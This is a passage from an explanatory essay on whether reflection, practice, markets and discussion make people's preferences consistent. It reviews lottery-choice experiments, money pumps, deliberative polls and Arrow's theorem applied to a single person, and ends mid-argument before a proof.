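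Reflection can sometimes remove a contradiction that comes from a hasty answer. Someone may say that killing is never acceptable, then make an exception for self-defence as soon as anyone asks. Her values need not have changed in those few seconds. More likely, her first answer was a hasty summary of them, and she could remove the contradiction with a moment's thought. The quick choices in the lottery experiments may have been hasty in the same way.

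Suppose consistency is the test of whether someone has reflected enough. Anyone who reports a cycle then needs to reflect more, so no report could count against the claim that reflection removes contradictions. The claim might still be true of an ideal that nobody reaches, but examples of people who became consistent would no longer support it, because examples of people who didn't could never have weakened it.

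Brandt's procedure requires a person to consider "all available relevant information" (quoted in Velleman 1988), and it looks safer because it specifies what she has to think about. But Brandt counts information as relevant only if thinking about it would affect what she wants. A critic can therefore always suppose that she has missed some relevant fact, and will know that it was relevant only when her desire changes.

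To make the reply testable, its defenders would have to say in advance what counts as enough reflection, without requiring consistency. They might require the woman to know the pay, hours and duties of each job, explain transitivity in her own words, work out correctly what the recruiter could do to her, answer the best arguments on both sides, and give the same answers six months later. She would need a standard too, since feeling that she has thought for long enough doesn't prove that she has. If she met it and kept her cyclic preferences, anyone who still considered her reflection incomplete should be able to name the fact she had missed or the step she had got wrong.

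## What do people do when shown their own contradictions?

At a symposium in Paris in May 1952, Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage to choose between pairs of imaginary lotteries, and Savage's choices violated expected utility theory, including his own version of it. That version rests on the *sure-thing principle*, which is closely related to independence and holds that if two options have the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. Savage thought again and reversed one of his choices. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he wrote that he had "corrected an error". He granted that preferences are subjective and so cannot be wrong in one sense, but he thought they could be wrong in a subtler one.

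Savage could also have removed the conflict by keeping both choices and giving up the principle. Allais thought it reasonable to violate the principle, and Savage had more to lose by giving it up than most people would. To find out what others would do, researchers have shown people their own conflicts and let them decide what, if anything, to change.

Kenneth MacCrimmon ran one of the first such experiments in 1968. He gave people choices designed to make them break several principles, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. As Bayle, Dubois and Varaine note in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), this early work suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it. But because the discussions were unscripted and led by an expert, it is hard to tell whether people were convinced or were deferring to him.

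In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people Allais-type choices without real money. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read an argument for respecting it, and those who had respected it read an argument for breaking it. When they all chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. The sample was tiny, but for decades most researchers concluded that such violations reflect what people really prefer.

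### Choosing a rule, then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, took up Savage's idea of an error. They call a violation a mistake if the person would not keep it once she understood both the axiom and her own choices. To look for such mistakes, they gave 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, three tasks:

1. **Choose rules.** Participants saw 18 rules, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, they could either adopt it or keep the choice for themselves. If someone adopted the transitivity rule and then chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters would give her A rather than C without asking.
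2. **Choose lotteries.** They made 33 choices, most of which came from earlier experiments where many people had broken an axiom.
3. **Deal with the clashes.** They saw each rule they had broken next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

Any of these decisions could determine a participant's pay, so she had a reason to take each one seriously. The session lasted about an hour and paid about $14.

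Six of the rules were standard axioms. Besides transitivity and independence, they were:

- *Irrelevant alternatives*: someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B. (Erna, the dinner guest who took an apple only when there was also an orange, broke this rule.)
- *Dominance*: if one lottery gives a better chance of beating any given amount, choose it.
- *Branch independence*: if two lotteries share a part, replacing that part with something else in both leaves the choice unchanged.
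- *Consistency*: someone who chooses A over B once always chooses A over B.

Another six rules were controls, each the opposite of an axiom. Under the control for transitivity, anyone who preferred A to B and B to C would get C rather than A, which makes a cycle. If people adopted rules merely to save effort or please the experimenter, they should have adopted the controls too. The last six rules were meaningless and made the pairs of opposites harder to spot.

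People adopted the axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the control rules about 10 per cent of the time. But those who adopted an axiom were no better at following it. They broke it in 30 per cent of the relevant choices, compared with 24 per cent for people who had not adopted it. The following table shows what people did about the clashes:

| Rule | Adopted it | Of those, broke it | Clashes | Changed lottery choices | Dropped the rule | Left both |
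|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 85% | 46% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 38% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 24% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 85% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

When lottery choices clashed with transitivity, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 27 of the 41 cases, dropped the rule in two and changed nothing in seven. In the other five (12 per cent), they made changes but were still inconsistent. When the clash was with independence, people changed their choices in only a third of cases and left the contradiction in place in nearly half.

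People changed their lottery choices to fit the control rules in 20 per cent of clashes, compared with 47 per cent for the axioms. In 22 cases, someone adopted the control rule that required a cycle and then broke it. They dropped the rule in half of these cases, and nobody changed their choices to form the required cycle.

### What kind of cycle did they correct?

Many of the transitivity violations probably had little in common with the cycle of the woman with three job offers, so the result may be weaker evidence than it seems that reflection removes cycles.

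One of the three tests of transitivity was a price list, a column of choices between a lottery and rising sums of money. Suppose someone takes $6 over the lottery, but further down the list takes the lottery over $7. She would obviously rather have $7 than $6, so her preferences form a cycle: the lottery over $7, $7 over $6, and $6 over the lottery. She probably has no good reason for switching back and forth. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that many people who had switched in this way corrected their choices when they saw the contradiction.

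The other two tests rarely produced violations. Bayle and colleagues suggest this is because one lottery was clearly better than the others, so the few violations probably came from inattention. They think some people may have switched deliberately on the price list, for example to get a mixture of safe and risky choices. Even so, probably few of the 27 corrections involved three judgements that the person could defend individually.

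Reversing any one of the three choices would remove such a cycle, as with the job offers. Participants could change any of them, but they also read an explanation of which choice followed from the rule, which may have drawn their attention to one choice. The experiment was not designed to study which choices people reversed, so it shows that people accepted a ranking but not why they settled on that ranking rather than another.

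### Does it hold for every axiom?

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. For each person, they calculated the share of violations of the axiom that the person had corrected by changing lottery choices, and compared it with the same share for the axiom's opposite. The axiom's share was significantly higher only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

The other four axioms may still have some appeal. When people's choices clashed with the consistency axiom, they changed those choices 79 per cent of the time, a higher rate than for any other axiom. But few people adopted the opposite of that axiom, which left only seven clashes for comparison, so the test had little chance of finding a difference.

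For independence, the evidence is stronger. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part of their experiment online with 500 people:

| | Independence | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the rule | 75% | 25% |
| Clashes | 471 | 216 |
| Changed lottery choices | 31% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 24% | 22% |
| Left both | 40% | 41% |
| Changed, still inconsistent | 5% | 6% |

Far more people adopted independence than its opposite. But people who broke a rule they had adopted responded in almost the same way whichever of the two rules it was. Their corrections may therefore reflect a general willingness to follow whatever rule they had picked, or confusion about both rules.

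Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment in March 2025 with 451 people in the United States. They tested the irrelevant-alternatives axiom because the effect had been strong in the original data and enough people had adopted the opposite rule for a comparison. People who had adopted and broken the axiom corrected an average of 21 per cent of their violations, while those who had adopted and broken the opposite rule corrected 7 per cent. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71 and 17 per cent. The difference is real, but about four out of five violations of the axiom in the new experiment remained uncorrected. It is also worrying that 51 per cent of the new participants adopted the opposite rule, under which they would receive the lottery they had just passed over, because many of them cannot have understood what they were agreeing to.

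### When people have a reason for the violation

The results look very different when people break an axiom for a reason. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, adapted the three-stage experiment for 349 people at the University of Bonn. They dropped the control and meaningless rules, and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. In the last stage, participants saw all their choices relevant to an axiom together, whether or not there was a clash.

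The researchers also picked lotteries that might tempt people to break an axiom in order to avoid regret. One set for transitivity looked like this:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone might choose B over A because she would hate to get €5 when she could have had €14. She might choose C over B to avoid getting €3 when she could have had €9, and A over C to avoid getting €9 when she could have had €24. In 1991, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden offered 100 people the same choices with smaller prizes, and 21 of them chose in this cycle.

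The cycle also resembles the ones in Tversky's experiment. From A to B to C, the top prize falls from €24 to €14 to €9, while the chance of winning it rises from 40 to 70 to 100 per cent. A person with this cycle chooses the safer option when comparing A with B or B with C, but the riskier one when comparing A with C.

In a revised version of the paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment as a response to the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who had proposed that researchers ask people whether they regard their own violations as irrational. Herweg and his coauthors count a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and choosing in line with it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it.

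In the main experiment, 237 people could see which prizes went together, as in the table above. Of these, 68 per cent adopted transitivity at the start and 28 per cent broke it at least once. The paper's percentages imply that about 30 people broke it intentionally and 11 by mistake. Another 26 were unclear cases, because they either corrected their choices but rejected the axiom or endorsed the axiom but still broke it. Across all four axioms, 70 per cent of the clear cases were intentional. Dominance was the only axiom with about as many mistakes as intentional violations.

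"Intentional" may be too strong a word, however. Herweg and colleagues count a violation as intentional even if someone turned down the choice assistant at the start, broke the axiom and then changed nothing. About 70 per cent of the intentional violations came from people who had turned down the assistant at the start. Some may have thought carefully and stood by their choices, while others may have just clicked through. Turning down the assistant also doesn't necessarily mean rejecting the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out about their own version that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to hand over the choice. When Herweg and colleagues left out everyone who had not adopted the axiom at the start, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73 per cent to roughly 44 per cent.

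A more direct comparison comes from the 112 remaining participants. They saw the Bonn lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which lists each lottery's prizes and chances without showing which prizes go together. Herweg and colleagues then analysed only the cases in which someone had adopted an axiom and broken it, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done. These are the results for transitivity:

| | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues |
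|---|---|---|
| Clashes | 41 | 42 |
| Changed lottery choices to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule | 5% | 31% |
| Left both | 17% | 64% |
| Changed, still inconsistent | 12% | 5% |

Both experiments used the same picture to explain transitivity, yet in Bonn nobody who had adopted the axiom and broken it changed their choices to fit it. These participants may have weighed the size of the prize and the chance of winning it differently in different comparisons, which would make their cycles much more like the one among the job offers. Regret is not a good explanation for their cycles, because they could not see what they would have won with the other lottery.

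The comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the lotteries, because the experiments also differed in language, wording and how people made revisions. Participants in Ohio read that their choices were inconsistent with the rule, while those in Bonn read only what the assistant would have chosen. Herweg and colleagues see the two sets of results as complementary. The contrast at least rules out any simple claim that people who endorse transitivity will correct a cycle once they see it.

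### Arguments on both sides

Showing people that they broke a rule they had adopted doesn't give them any argument against the rule. Herweg and colleagues contrast this approach with that of Humphrey and Kruse, who returned to Slovic and Tversky's method in 2024 and 2025 with more people and real money.

In the first of these experiments, 147 people made 30 choices, including an Allais pair. They then saw the two Allais choices again, with an argument for doing the opposite of what they had done, and chose once more:

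| First choices | Argument they read | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Respected the sure-thing principle (87 people) | Allais's case for breaking it | 33 (38%) |
| Broke it (60 people) | Savage's case for respecting it | 32 (53%) |

Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers, but fewer people read it, so about as many people switched in each direction. Sixty people broke the principle before reading the arguments, and 61 broke it afterwards.

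The mix of violations changed, though. People can violate the principle in two ways with these lotteries. Allais defended taking the safe option when it is certain and the risky one when it is not. Nobody seems to have defended the reverse. The two patterns were about equally common at first, but after the arguments 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's. Sixteen people switched from the reverse pattern to respecting the principle, while only two moved the other way. Reflection seems to have removed many of the violations that nobody defends, while the kind Allais defended became more common. Bayle and colleagues report that in the second experiment, too, people still violated independence after reading the case for it.

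Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball tried a third approach in a working paper, *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), by not mentioning the axioms. They presented people with the same retirement investment decision in different ways, for example as a single lottery and as a two-stage lottery. Later they showed people both versions together, pointed out the inconsistency and let them reconsider. According to Herweg and colleagues, people on average revised their choices toward what the independence axiom requires.

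This seems to conflict with Humphrey and Kruse's results, but the two experiments confronted people with different contradictions. Someone who answers a question differently when it comes in two stages is reacting to how the question was put, as in the disease experiment, and has little reason to defend both answers. Someone with Allais's preferences can defend them by appealing to the value of certainty.

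### Why violations survive

The simplest explanation is that some axioms appeal to people more than others. This fits the finding, both in Ohio and in the replication, that people corrected more violations of the rule about irrelevant alternatives than of the opposite rule. It also fits the finding that Allais's pattern persisted after people had read Savage's argument. But it cannot explain why people in Ohio settled two thirds of their clashes with transitivity by changing their lottery choices, while nobody did so in the comparable part of the Bonn experiment. Transitivity seems to appeal to most people in the abstract, but much less when following it means giving up a choice they had a reason for.

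People may also fail to see what is wrong. The clearest evidence comes from dominance, which was the most popular axiom in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and also the one people most often left broken. One of the pairs looked like this:

| First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $2 |
| 5% chance of $16 | 5% chance of $3 |
| 85% chance of $19 | 90% chance of $19 |

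Anyone who compares the lotteries line by line will find the first and last lines similar and notice that $16 is much better than $3. But if we write the same chances as 100 numbered tickets, the second lottery is never worse:

| | Tickets 1–5 | Tickets 6–10 | Tickets 11–15 | Tickets 16–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | $2 | $2 | $16 | $19 |
| Second lottery | $2 | $3 | $19 | $19 |

It is hard to think of a reason to want the first lottery, yet people kept 49 per cent of their choices that violated dominance, even after reading an explanation. An unrevised choice is therefore not necessarily a considered rejection of the axiom.

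The Bonn experiment supports the same conclusion. 52 per cent of people violated dominance at least once when the lotteries appeared in a format that showed which prizes went together, but nobody did when the same lotteries appeared as simple lists of prizes and chances. Herweg and colleagues think the first format draws attention to possible regret, but it also makes the better lottery harder to spot.

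Bayle and colleagues favour complexity as the explanation for differences between axioms, because dominance, independence and branch independence all involve mixtures of lotteries, while transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives do not. They also suggest that people who keep violating independence are rejecting it. These explanations conflict, since people cannot reject a principle they have not understood. The experiments do not show which is right, though people who still violate the sure-thing principle after reading a full argument for it are more likely to be rejecting it.

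Some people may have revised their choices to please the experimenter. The control rules show that participants did not agree to just anything, but Benjamin and his coauthors doubted that this was enough to exclude the possibility. In their view, presenting a plausible rule implicitly argues for it, and Nielsen and Rehbeck gave participants no counterarguments. The obviously bad rules might even have made the good ones look better. In Bonn, where there were no bad rules, people adopted the four axioms only 61 per cent of the time.

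Savage's written argument changed 53 per cent of minds, and Allais's changed 38 per cent. If people had simply followed the experimenter's advice, the two shares should have been about the same. The content of the arguments therefore seems to have mattered, although some people may still have wanted to seem open to advice.

Fatigue probably had the opposite effect, making people more likely to leave contradictions in place. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 31 per cent of contradictions in place the first time they faced a clash with a given axiom and 40 per cent the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where people paid $1 to choose for themselves instead of adopting a rule, and so tended to face more clashes, the figure rose from 33 to 65 per cent, which is too much to put down to chance.

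### A few minutes and a few dollars

None of this comes close to idealised reflection, or even to the six-month test suggested in the last section for the woman with the job offers. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who changed their lottery choices to fit the independence axiom took about 28 seconds to make their first click, while those who dropped the axiom took about 41. Some of those who changed their choices may have been glad of a rule that settled a difficult decision. One participant said the choices she switched were the ones that had troubled her most.

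The same experiment included a test of cognitive reflection, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. Among people with below-average scores, 36 per cent changed their choices to fit independence and 17 per cent dropped the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, 27 per cent changed their choices and 30 per cent dropped the axiom. If careful thought led people to accept independence, we might expect the higher scorers to change their choices more often and drop the axiom less often. But the test is a rough measure of how carefully someone thinks, and the result may not carry over to transitivity.

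The small stakes also make it hard to generalise. Switching lotteries for the sake of consistency means giving up very little, whereas the woman with the job offers would have to give up a judgement about how she wants to spend her working life. She might hold on to it more firmly, but she would also have a much better reason to examine it.

People often keep a contradiction after noticing it, even when they have endorsed the principle they are breaking. Those who do remove it often seem to be correcting something they had no reason to defend, such as a mistake on a price list. The Bonn experiment comes closest to testing a reasoned cycle. In 95 per cent of cases there, people who had adopted transitivity either gave it up or kept the contradiction. They might have decided differently after a week's thought, or after hearing about money pumps. Participants in Ohio, Bonn and the first of Humphrey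 and Kruse's experiments finished in a single session, so nobody knows how many of those who changed their minds would have stood by their new choices the next day.

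## Do experience, repetition and discussion make people more consistent?

In everyday life, people trade, face the same decision again, spend years studying a subject or talk things over with others. If their contradictions fade as they do so, people could become consistent without an experimenter showing them an axiom and the choices that broke it, which rarely happens outside the laboratory.

### Discovering what you want

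The economist Charles Plott proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis* in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to Sugden's *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Plott held that each person already has coherent preferences, but that biases can hide them when a task is unfamiliar. With enough practice and enough at stake, people arrive at "considered choices" that reflect those preferences. On this view, a student pricing a bet for the first time is estimating what it is already worth to him, and his estimates will improve with practice.

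The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott used psychology to explain people's errors but assumed their rational choices needed no explanation. He compared this with explaining only the illusions in human vision. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance, and the same habit helps them judge distances correctly at other times. If traders become more consistent, we need to know why before we can say that they discovered anything.

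Losing money might make people more consistent. A student interviewed for Lichtenstein and Slovic's study had put a higher price on the bet he rejected than on the one he chose, and the interviewer took him through a money pump. He paid 550 points for the bet he had rejected, swapped it for the one he preferred, and sold that for 401, losing 149 points. He laughed, asked how many times they were going to do this, and agreed that his answers were inconsistent. But when the interviewer asked if he wanted to change any of them, he said he would have to think a lot more.

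In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) traded repeatedly against participants who contradicted themselves in the same way. The preference reversals faded after a few losing trades, but the participants may have learned only how to avoid losing to that trader. As with the recruiter's scheme, the losses gave them no reason to change their prices rather than their choice.

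### What markets teach

Ordinary markets punish inconsistency less harshly than a money pump does. Economists often use auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to her. In one set of experiments, after people had bid on bets in such an auction five times, their bids mostly agreed with their choices between them. Pricing the bets five times without a market did not have the same result.

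Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, ran the auctions for longer. A moderate amount of experience removed the usual reversal, in which people choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher. With more experience, the opposite reversal began to appear. Braga and colleagues found strong evidence that people lowered their bids after a bad outcome.

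That habit could explain both results. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets, the riskier bet loses two times out of three and the safer one almost never loses. Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet but bids $5.00 for the riskier one and $3.80 for the safer one. Each time a bet loses, she cuts her next bid for it by 10 per cent. After the riskier bet has lost three times, she bids $3.65 for it, which is less than she bids for the safer one, so her bids agree with her choice.

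Now suppose a man starts with the same bids and the same habit but would choose the riskier bet, so he is consistent at first. After three losses he still chooses the riskier bet but bids more for the safer one, so the market has made him inconsistent. Neither of them learned anything new about the bets, because they knew the odds from the start.

Prices might also shape preferences directly. If people take the last market price as a guide to what a bet is worth, their bids will drift towards it. Braga and colleagues found little sign of this, though other researchers have found bids moving towards earlier prices. Where it happens, two similar people could both become perfectly consistent but end up with different values because one traded in a market with high prices and the other in a market with low prices. A better test of Plott's hypothesis would therefore be to put similar people in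 different markets and check whether they end up valuing things the same way.

Evidence from outside the laboratory more strongly suggests that market experience makes people consistent. Professional futures traders show the Allais pattern less often than students do, and experienced consumers show a smaller gap between what they would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. But this may be because consistent people are more likely to become traders. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2011) addressed this problem by giving people market experience in a field experiment, and concluded that experience alone can remove the gap between buying and selling prices. However, Sugden reports that in experiments he ran with colleagues, people often kept violating expected utility theory after repeated practice with real incentives, sometimes in markets.

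### The same fifteen choices, five times

Markets combine practice with feedback. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, tested practice alone. They gave 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn 15 menus of two, three or four lotteries, and showed each menu five times. Participants saw no lottery outcomes until the end, when the computer drew one of their 75 decisions to determine their pay. They could answer "I'm not choosing now", but if the computer drew that decision, they had to choose on the spot and lost 50 cents or 50 pence.

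The first and last rounds showed the menus in the same order:

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| All choices fitted a single strict ranking | 34% | 57% |
| They also fitted expected utility theory | 24% | 40% |
| Broke transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Broke independence | 32% | 25% |
| Broke dominance | 7% | 3% |
| Postponed at least one choice | 16% | 15% |
| Average time per choice | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

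Most measures improved steadily from round to round. People who became consistent answered 63 per cent of the questions on a test of cognitive ability correctly, compared with 58 per cent for those who never became consistent.

These figures depend on the assumption that everyone strictly prefers one of any two lotteries. Someone who rates two lotteries as equally good might pick one in the first round and the other in the second without contradicting herself. Dohmen and Gerasimou therefore combined each person's five rounds and counted every lottery she had picked from a menu as one of her best options in that menu. By this standard, 80 people (26 per cent) were consistent across all 75 decisions, 46 of them only because the test allowed for indifference. The test is generous because it also counts a slip or a change of mind as indifference.

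About half of the participants broke transitivity when their five rounds were combined, but none chose A over B, B over C and C over A in all five rounds. This is weaker evidence against settled cycles than it may seem, because meeting that standard takes 15 choices without a mistake. Someone with a settled cycle who made a mistake on one choice in ten would meet it only about one time in five.

The trio on which people broke transitivity most often looks rather like Tversky's lotteries:

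| Lottery | Chance of nothing | Chance of €10 | Chance of €20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Second | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Each lottery in the list offers a better chance of the top prize than the one before it, but also a higher risk of winning nothing, and all three pay €12 on average. People broke transitivity more often with this trio than with any other, though still only 9 per cent of the time. Dohmen and Gerasimou find the trio's higher rate puzzling, and suggest that some people may have been indifferent between the lotteries.

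Repetition did nothing to close gaps. People postponed about as many choices in the last round as in the first, although someone who is merely indifferent has no reason to risk 50 cents. They most often postponed a choice between these two lotteries, which both pay €6 on average:

- a 15 per cent chance of €10 and a 22.5 per cent chance of €20
- a 20 per cent chance of €9 and a 17.5 per cent chance of €24

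Twenty people postponed this choice all five times. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that such gaps in people's preferences may be what the economist Amartya Sen called *assertive*, meaning that the person believes the options cannot be ranked. If so, more thought would not close them. But some of the twenty may just have disliked the awkward percentages and thought the prizes were too small to be worth the effort.

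### One ranking or several?

If practice reveals a ranking that people already had, they should keep that ranking once they have found it. Of the 81 people whose choices fitted a strict ranking in both of the first two rounds, only 42 revealed the same preferences both times. Of the 141 whose choices fitted one in both of the last two rounds, 99 revealed the same preferences, while the other 42 still changed their ranking. Many people were therefore consistent within each round before they settled on one ranking.

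Dohmen and Gerasimou also asked people about pairs of lotteries on which their first and last choices differed, without saying which choice had come first. In 71 per cent of these cases, people said they preferred the one they had chosen last. This fits the idea that they had learned their preferences, but they may also have remembered their latest answer.

A simple rule could produce the same improvement. Suppose someone decides halfway through the experiment always to take the lottery with the smallest chance of paying nothing, and to break ties by taking the larger top prize. She would then choose quickly and pass every test in the table, including transitivity, independence and dominance. We couldn't tell from her choices whether she adopted the rule after thinking carefully about what she wanted or because she was bored after 40 decisions.

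### Philosophers and the runaway trolley

People who have spent years thinking about a question should be less swayed by how it is presented. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) tested this in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They asked professional philosophers and other academics about versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts. In one version, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, he can stop it only by pushing a man into its path.

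Most people find the push worse than the diversion, but they tend to judge the diversion more harshly if they have just condemned the push than if they see the diversion first. The philosophers were no less affected by this order than the other academics, and no less affected by the wording of a version of the disease problem.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions and descriptions of the case. This did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who already knew the problems, said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, or claimed expertise on the issue. A short wait is a weak test of reflection, but people with stable opinions had presumably done most of their thinking before the experiment.

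As in the original disease experiment, the effect could appear without anyone contradicting themselves. A philosopher who condemns both actions and one who judges them differently can each have a consistent view. The wish to be consistent may even help cause the order effect, because a person who has said that it is wrong to kill one man to save five may feel some pressure to say the same about the next case.

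People sometimes end up with the same answer whichever question they are asked first. In an email to Sugden, Kahneman described asking people whether they would replace a lost theatre ticket, and whether they would buy a ticket after losing the same amount in cash. Those asked about the lost ticket first often said they would not buy another, then switched to buying when asked about the cash. Those asked about the cash first said they would buy a ticket, and kept to that answer when asked about the lost ticket. Kahneman took this to mean that people trusted their answer about the cash more. His study was informal and he gave no figures, but this is the kind of result the discovered preference hypothesis predicts, whereas the trolley judgements fit the hypothesis less well.

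### Cycles in a group

Discussion can also make a *group* more consistent, even when no member has cyclic preferences. Suppose residents are voting on a speed limit. A third of them rank the options 20, 30, 40 miles an hour, another third rank them 30, 40, 20, and the rest rank them 40, 20, 30. Majorities of two to one then prefer 20 to 30, 30 to 40, and 40 to 20, which is Condorcet's paradox again.

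There would be no cycle without the residents who rank the limits 40, 20, 30, because they like both extremes better than the compromise. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be arranged along a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With the speed limits in numerical order, this means nobody ranks 30 last.

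The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s why this prevents majority cycles. When an odd number of residents are lined up by their favourite limit, one of them is in the middle. If her favourite is 30, then 30 beats 20, because she and everyone whose favourite is at least as high as hers form a majority. It also beats 40, because she and everyone whose favourite is at least as low as hers form a majority too. Since 30 beats both other limits, the majority's preferences cannot form a cycle, even if the residents disagree strongly about which limit is best.

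In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether discussion brings people closer to this condition. They used deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and then answers again. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same line. With three options and no ties, you can find this share by putting in the middle the option that the fewest people rank last. If 30 of 100 people rank that option last before the discussion and 12 do afterwards, the share rises from 70 to 88 per cent.

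On average, participants moved closer to single-peakedness. The shift was larger on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Discussion seems to have helped participants see the issue as a choice along one dimension, such as more or less public spending. Agreement did not generally increase, so the shift was not a side effect of people coming to agree.

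A high share of single-peaked preferences makes a cycle less likely but does not rule one out. If 49 residents rank the limits 20, 30, 40 from best to worst, another 49 rank them 30, 40, 20, and two rank them 40, 20, 30, then 98 per cent have single-peaked preferences. Yet majorities prefer 20 to 30 by 51 to 49, 30 to 40 by 98 to 2, and 40 to 20 by 51 to 49.

We shouldn't expect the same remedy to work for the woman with three job offers. In her case, pay, commute and interest take the place of the voters, and each job comes last on one of them. A good discussion can change how residents rank their options, but thinking won't shorten her journey to the bank. A different remedy would be for her to change how much she cares about the journey.

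### Lasting change and better judgement

It is hard to say how long these improvements last. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, 90 per cent of people who were consistent in the fourth round were still consistent in the fifth, but the rounds were minutes apart. They also describe an experiment by John Hey (2001), who showed 53 people the same 100 pairs of lotteries in five sessions at least two days apart. Hey's results gave no evidence that people became more rational over time. Deliberative polls compare answers before and after the event, so they show that discussion can change the structure of opinion, but not whether the change lasts.

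The benefit of practice without feedback is also uncertain. In a 2006 experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker, people's choices moved closer to expected utility theory when they saw the result of each lottery, but not when they could learn only by thinking. But in 2015 Birnbaum and Schmidt found that violations of the theory decreased when 54 people faced the same 20 pairs of lotteries four times. Both experiments were small, so Dohmen and Gerasimou's much larger experiment is better evidence that people can become more consistent without feedback, at least within an hour.

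We need a standard other than consistency to say that people's judgement improved. Dominance is one, since nobody has a good reason to violate it, so the fall in dominance violations from 7 to 3 per cent is a real but small improvement. Deliberative polls provide a different kind of evidence: the people who seemed to deliberate best moved furthest towards single-peakedness. The auctions are less encouraging, since bidders could reach consistency by overreacting to losses and then overshoot it.

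Careful deliberation can replace one consistent ranking with another without correcting a mistake. *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) models a person who knows all the relevant facts and already has a consistent ranking, then thinks harder about one consideration. In the model, she can reverse a preference only in favour of an option that is better in that respect, and she doesn't have to reverse any.

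Suppose the woman has settled on the ranking bank, council, museum, and a friend asks her to think more about her commute. The council is closer than the museum, so she must keep it above the museum. That leaves three possible rankings:

1. Bank, council, museum
2. Council, bank, museum
3. Council, museum, bank

If the friend had asked about interesting work instead, she would have had to keep the bank above the council, so she might have put the museum first but could not have put the council first. Each of these rankings is consistent, and she has the same facts whichever question her friend asks.

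## Can some conflicts survive full reflection?

Participants in these experiments had limited time and imperfect reasoning, so the results cannot show whether a conflict would survive idealised reflection. Philosophers and economists have approached that question by looking for conflicts that involve no mistake. The best-known candidates come from a theorem about voting, long series of slightly different pains, and pairs of options that nobody seems able to rank.

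### Values as voters

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. His proof doesn't require the voters to be people, and in 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied it to a single person in an essay on Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. Vienneau (2010) uses the term "Faustian agents". The philosopher Gregory Kavka later argued that individual choice faces much the same difficulty as collective choice.

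For the woman with three job offers, the voters are pay, commute and interest. Here are Arrow's conditions, as Livson and Prokopenko list them, applied to her:

| Condition | What it means for the woman |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Her method gives an answer however her values happen to rank the jobs |
| Unanimity | If all three values rank one job above another, so does she |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How she ranks two jobs depends only on how her values rank those two |
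| Non-dictatorship | No single value gets its way every time |
| Transitivity | Her overall preferences never form a cycle |

(The third condition shares its name with the rule about menus in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, but it is a different condition.)

With at least three options and two values, no method can meet all five. Leaving ties aside, the proof for her case is short:
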